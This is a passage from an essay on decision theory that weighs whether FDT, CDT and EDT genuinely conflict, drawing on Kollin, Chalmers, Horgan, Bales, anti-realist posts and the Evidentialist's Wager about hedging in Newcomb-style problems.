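People may also disagree about what decision theory is for. Philosophers mostly want a norm of rational choice, whereas AI researchers often want to know what to build. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who attributes much of the philosophers' lack of interest in theories like FDT to a "semantic disagreement" of this kind. The post proposes keeping the name "decision theory" for the study of which choices are rational, and "commitment theory" for the study of what an agent should have committed herself to. In a footnote, its author favors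 another view and expects this one to fail in the end because nobody can avoid the metaphysics.

FDT's inventors treat it as answering the same question as CDT and EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares present FDT as a normative principle for action. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares describe CDT and EDT as the leading theories of rational action, then offer FDT as a better one. They may be wrong about which question FDT answers, but that would have to be argued.

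### Kollin on what an agent is

Sylvester Kollin argued along these lines in 2022 that we can't directly compare FDT with CDT and EDT. Kollin uses a grid suggested by Scott Garrabrant that separates three choices. An agent can judge acts by their effects or by the news they bring. She can use everything she has observed, or she can be "updateless" and follow the policy that looked best beforehand. Finally, we can think of her as one physical thing or as an algorithm that may run in several places.

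| | Agent as a physical thing | Agent as an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Effects, using all observations | CDT | Timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT |
| Effects, updateless | Updateless CDT | FDT |
| News, using all observations | EDT | An evidential version of timeless decision theory |
| News, updateless | Updateless EDT | An updateless evidential theory for algorithms |

Kollin thinks choosing a column is a question about what agents are, which we should settle before we compare decision theories. FDT and ordinary CDT differ in both row and column. In the prisoner's dilemma between twins who reason identically, the difference in rows doesn't matter, because neither twin has observed anything she would need to set aside. On Kollin's account, followers of FDT stay silent only because they count the twin as another instance of themselves. They therefore face a different problem from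 followers of CDT, so we can't show which theory is better by adding up the years in prison.

Kollin supports this by inventing a genetic decision theory, in which people with the same genes count as a single agent. In a prisoner's dilemma, identical twins who accept the theory both stay silent and serve one year each, while twins who follow CDT serve five years each. Nobody would conclude from the shorter sentences that identical twins are one agent.

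A reader replied that the genetic theory is mistaken because identical twins often choose differently. The reader said CDT makes a similar mistake when a predictor has a copy of the agent. Kollin agreed about the genes but thought this supported the argument, since we reject the genetic theory for being inaccurate, regardless of how much its followers earn. Kollin added that followers of CDT can know about the copy and still not care about it, because they have no causal connection with it.

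This is a good objection to comparing results without saying which disagreement the comparison is meant to settle, but it doesn't show that the theories' advice can't be compared. A prisoner can stay silent or confess, and the theories recommend different acts however she counts agents. EDT also recommends silence, even if she regards her twin as a separate person, so two people can agree about what an agent is and still disagree about what she should do.

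### A test for verbal disputes

The philosopher William James described campers arguing about whether a man goes round a squirrel. The man walks round a tree, and the squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. He goes round the squirrel if "go round" means passing to its north, east, south and west, but not if it means passing its front, one side, its back and the other side. Once the campers have separated the two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

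David Chalmers developed this into a general test in 2011. We replace the disputed word with a different term for each side's meaning and see whether any disagreement remains. Suppose we call an act *c-rational* if it has the best expected effects, *e-rational* if it would be the best news, and *f-rational* if it is the best output for the agent's decision function. Lewis, Ahmed and Yudkowsky could all agree that in Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is c-rational and one-boxing is e-rational and f-rational.

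Even if the theories answer different questions, someone facing Newcomb's problem still has to take the thousand dollars or leave it. If Lewis advises her to take it and Ahmed advises her not to, she can't follow both. Neither would withdraw his advice on learning that the other used "rational" differently. We could distinguish a causal "should" from an evidential one, but she would still have to decide which to act on. Chalmers allowed that we may eventually reach words, perhaps including "ought", that we can't replace with anything more basic.

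Some arguments between philosophers and engineers may be only verbal. Suppose a philosopher holds that two-boxing is rational, and an engineer holds that it is rational to build a one-boxer before the predictor examines it. If we replace "rational" with "having the best effects", the philosopher's claim is about choosing boxes and the engineer's is about building the agent, so they may agree about both. But if the predictor has already examined the design, an engineer who follows CDT and one who follows FDT will write different programs, so their disagreement isn't verbal.

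The test assumes that someone could really face Newcomb's problem, which some philosophers doubt. *Against Newcomb* (2025) recounts José Luis Bermúdez's 2018 argument that a person in a genuine Newcomb problem must be able to see for herself that CDT and EDT conflict, which requires knowing her own credences and utilities. Bermúdez thinks that in the proposed real-life examples, someone who knows these already knows whatever her act could have revealed, so the theories agree. This is the tickle defence again, and an opponent can reply, as Lewis did, that people don't always know their own motives.

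The blog post goes further and argues that nobody can rationally believe she is in Newcomb's problem. To believe this, she would have to know that the prediction will probably match her act, without relying on evidence about which act she will perform. According to the post, she could learn this only by checking the prediction against her act or by knowing of a mechanism that links them, and such a mechanism would either leave her no decision to make or leave the match uncertain. This seems to overlook track records. We can know that the forecast for tomorrow is probably right before we hear it or see the weather, because past forecasts were usually right. Someone who has watched the predictor get 990 of 1,000 people right, including people who thought hard about the boxes, has similar grounds for expecting it to be right about her.

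### Horgan's stalemate

Horgan defended one-boxing but concluded that he couldn't show that two-boxers are wrong. He began with Lewis's view that claims about what would have happened are vague. We usually hold the past fixed, as when we say that if the match hadn't been struck, it wouldn't have lit. In special contexts we reason backwards and say that if the match hadn't lit, it wouldn't have been struck. One-boxers reason backwards from the choice to the prediction, while two-boxers hold the prediction fixed.

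*Against Newcomb* quotes two arguments from Horgan that use the word "power" in correspondingly different ways. Both concern a predictor who is never wrong:

- The two-boxer reasons that if the opaque box is full, she has the power to get $1,001,000 or $1,000,000. If it is empty, she has the power to get $1,000 or nothing. In both cases she gets the better result by taking both boxes.
- The one-boxer reasons that the prediction will be right whatever she does, so she lacks the power to make it wrong. She has the power to get $1,000,000 by taking one box or $1,000 by taking both, so she should take one.

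We can relabel these two kinds of power too, as power with the contents held fixed and power with the predictor's success held fixed. Both players can then agree about what they have the power to do in each sense. They still disagree about which sense should guide the choice, and Horgan found no argument that would force a two-boxer to adopt his.

Horgan tried to make the one-boxer's kind of power more vivid by imagining a hungry prisoner who will be executed tomorrow. One box holds a delicious meal, which the prisoner can eat only if he takes both boxes. The other holds a note that will set him free if the infallible predictor expected him to leave the meal. Horgan suspected that most two-boxers would leave the meal and grumble about it afterwards. *Against Newcomb* answers that fear may excuse a wrong choice but doesn't make it right. The reply is fair because the prisoner's situation has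 the same structure as the original problem.

Horgan eventually concluded that the ordinary concept of practical rationality includes standards that can conflict, according to the publisher's summary of his *Essays on Paradoxes*. In Newcomb's problem, these are maximising expected utility, which he thinks favours taking one box, and avoiding dominated acts, which favours taking both. Whatever the player does, she violates one of them. Horgan would take one box himself, because he would rather regret leaving $1,000 behind than regret being the kind of person the predictor expected to take both. He offers this as a fact about his feelings, and a two-boxer may feel differently.

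Cases with time travel and foreknowledge may not break the stalemate either. Nikk Effingham and Huw Price argue that in some of them, information about the future makes it rational to choose as an evidentialist would. Bourne and Caddick Bourne grant that these cases have some intuitive appeal but find neither philosopher's position compelling.

### Pluralism and the demand for one answer

Adam Bales (not the Bales who defended act-utilitarianism) also thinks both theories capture part of the truth about rational choice. He argues in *Decision-Theoretic Pluralism* that rational permissibility is indeterminate, and that CDT and EDT each correspond to one "sharpening" of it. A sharpening makes a vague term exact, for example by stipulating that a man is tall if he is at least 183 centimetres. On a common account of vagueness, a claim is definitely true only if it is true on every acceptable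 sharpening. On this account, a man of two metres is definitely tall, but a man of 181 centimetres is neither definitely tall nor definitely not tall.

Suppose the player in Newcomb's problem can also walk away with nothing. CDT and EDT both forbid that, so on this view it is definitely impermissible. EDT's sharpening permits only one-boxing and CDT's permits only two-boxing, so neither choice is definitely permissible or definitely impermissible. Her position is more comfortable than on Horgan's view, because she can one-box or two-box without definitely doing anything wrong.

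Pluralism would explain why clever people have argued for so long without agreeing. Bales (2018), in *Richness and rationality*, holds that the "why ain'cha rich?" argument ends in deadlock and that Hare and Hedden's variant doesn't break it. But deadlock is weak evidence that a question has no definite answer, since people can also get stuck on questions that have one.

Those who want a single answer can point out that deliberation has to end in one act. If a lawyer tells a client that a contract is legal and an accountant tells her it will ruin her, she still asks what to do, all things considered. Causal theorists answer that kind of question when they argue, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does, that a chooser should try to bring about good results rather than merely obtain signs of them. If they are right, EDT is mistaken about what deliberation should aim at.

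Having to act doesn't prove that one act is right, though. A diner has to order something even if there is no particular dish she ought to order. Nozick made a more suggestive observation in 1993. Many people who would take both boxes for an extra $1,000 are much more willing to leave the transparent box if it holds only $1, and many one-boxers become willing to take both if the transparent box holds $900,000. With an excellent predictor, CDT and EDT still conflict in each version, so people seem to be weighing causal and evidential reasons against each other. That would be hard to explain if the theories didn't bear on the same decision.

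### The view that no fact settles it

The author of *Decision Theory Anti-realism* thinks that asking which decision theory is best is more like asking which programming language is best than like asking about the chemical structure of benzene. The post lists eight ways to make "better" precise, which include these:

- We imagine a miracle that overrides the agent's programming at the moment of choice. The prediction is already in place, so the act that CDT recommends does best.
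- We look at the agents who actually make each choice. The choice that EDT recommends then does best, more or less by definition.
- We compare programmers who build agents to prefer different choices. The result depends on the problems those agents meet.

Once we have picked a version, the post argues, we can work out which theory wins and have nothing left to debate.

One reader objected that people before modern chemistry could have said the same about materials. Cooks, metalworkers and alchemists each had a way of thinking about materials that was useful for some purposes, and it might have seemed that none was best. Then chemists found one that was far more accurate and useful than the others. Decision theory has also made progress, for example with probability theory, and may make more. Another reader answered that the comparison works only if we have a purpose, such as making useful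 agents, and that most debates about decision theory don't seem to be about usefulness.

A further objection is that "better" is vague but not empty. A theory that always picks the first option in alphabetical order would do badly in ordinary life on any of the eight versions. So it can be a fact that CDT and EDT are both better than the alphabetical theory, even if there is no fact about which of the two is better. That brings anti-realism close to Bales's view, except that the post's author thinks the remaining question is probably meaningless or unimportant.

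Anti-realists don't have to treat the dispute as verbal, either. Two friends who share a car may disagree about whether to drive to the sea or the mountains while agreeing on every fact about both. They want incompatible things, so clarifying their words won't settle the disagreement. The philosopher Charles Stevenson called this disagreement in attitude. A one-boxer and a two-boxer could disagree in this way about what to do with the boxes, even if neither is mistaken about anything.

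### Uncertainty between theories

Many people are unsure which theory to accept. Someone might be 90% confident in CDT and 10% confident in EDT, for example, even though she knows which act has better effects and which would be better news. Her uncertainty therefore presupposes a further question, about what she ought to do, on which at most one of the theories is right.

In *The Evidentialist's Wager* (2021), MacAskill, Aron Vallinder, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues argue that such a person should hedge. If much more is at stake according to one theory, she should give its advice extra weight, much as people insure against unlikely disasters. One way to do this is to multiply each theory's stakes by her credence in it. Let *c* be her credence in EDT, and suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. According to EDT, one-boxing is better by $979,000, and according to CDT, two-boxing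 is better by $1,000. She should one-box if

*c* × 979,000 > (1 − *c*) × 1,000

which is true whenever *c* is above about 0.001. Even someone who is 99% confident in CDT should then leave the thousand dollars behind. If the transparent box holds $900,000 instead, she should leave it only if she is about 92% confident in EDT. Hedging would therefore explain the pattern Nozick noticed.

The wager is about an altruist choosing between boxes of medicine, where each dose saves one life. The transparent box holds four doses. The opaque box holds ten if a predictor who is right 80% of the time expected her to leave the transparent box. According to EDT, leaving it saves two more lives on average (8 against 6). According to CDT, taking both boxes saves four more. If she is 90% confident in CDT and 10% confident in EDT, she weights each difference by her confidence in the theory. This gives 0.9 ×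 4 = 3.6 lives in favor of taking both boxes and 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 in favor of leaving the transparent one, so she takes both.

Now suppose that she is one of *n* people, all far apart, who face the same choice with their own boxes and patients, and that the others all choose as she does. According to EDT, her leaving the four doses is evidence that everyone will, so the stakes rise to 2*n* lives. According to CDT, the stakes are still four lives, because she can't affect what anyone else does. The comparison is now between 0.2*n* and 3.6, so she should leave the doses if *n* is at least 19. MacAskill and his co-authors argue that in a large enough universe, an altruist should often act as EDT recommends even if she thinks CDT is considerably more likely to be right.

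This calculation needs a common scale. We can defend one by pointing out that both theories count lives in the same way and differ only in the probabilities they use. When an act provides no evidence about anything it doesn't cause, the theories also agree on how much better it is than the alternatives. But someone could rescale the theories so that the same amount is always at stake under each, and she would then follow whichever she found more credible.

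A more troubling objection is that a very small credence in one theory can determine the choice. If she gives EDT only one chance in a million, about two million such people are enough to make her leave the medicine. "The Evidentialist's Wager" states its hedging principle for credences that aren't very different, which avoids the most extreme cases but doesn't settle how different the credences can be. Some causal theorists will reject hedging altogether, because they think a person should do what the correct theory recommends whether or not she is confident in it.

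If the theories don't compete, 0.1 must mean something else. For an anti-realist, it could be her credence that she would come to favour EDT if she thought about it for longer. On Bales's view, it can't be her credence that EDT alone is determinately correct, because he thinks it isn't. She could still give a tenth of the weight in her decision to the news an act brings, just as someone choosing a hotel might give some weight to quiet and more to price. The arithmetic would be the same, but she would be balancing two concerns rather than hedging between theories. The difference would show if she became certain that CDT was the one correct theory of rational choice, because if she had been hedging, she would then take all the medicine she could reach.
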